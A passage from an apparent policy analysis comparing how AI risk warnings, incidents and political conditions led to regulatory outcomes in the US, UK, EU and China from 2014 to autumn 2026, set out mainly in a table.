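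Warnings still risk being seen as false alarms. Coxon's mentions the end of the decade, which is much more specific than anything in the extinction statement. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, his critics will be able to cite that date against him.

The table sets these cases beside the 2023 shift in the US and Britain.

| Case | Expert warnings | Product or incident | Proposal ready to use | Political conditions | Outcome |
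|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2014–17 | Prominent, but the 2015 letter asked only for research | AlphaGo, which the public could watch but not use | Little beyond research plans | No company pressing for licences | Reports and research goals |
| EU governments, 2021–22 | Little public role | GPT-3, known mainly to specialists | A draft law to amend | Lobbying on both sides | An agreed text with delayed duties |
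| China, 2023 | Marginal | ChatGPT and local rivals | Existing rules on algorithms and deepfakes | State control of online content | Binding filing and security assessment |
| European Parliament, 2023 | Members cited the pause letter | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Draft duties by mid-March | Three large governments resisted | Call for a summit; binding duties in the final Act |
| US and UK, 2023 | Frequent and prominent | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Specialist papers; company offers | Receptive leaders, cautious legislatures | US reporting duties; UK summit and institute |
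| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Broad list of signatories | Chatbots in everyday use | A ban in outline | US administration opposed to regulation | No government adopted it |
| US, autumn 2026 | Coxon, backed by colleagues | The Hugging Face attack | Several bills | Many legislators alarmed; president opposed | Voluntary accord; stronger bills pending |
| UK, autumn 2026 | Coxon; the government's own institute | The Hugging Face attack; an attack on a UK department | A private member's bill | Government wanted an international deal | Four proposed guardrails; no new AI safety law |
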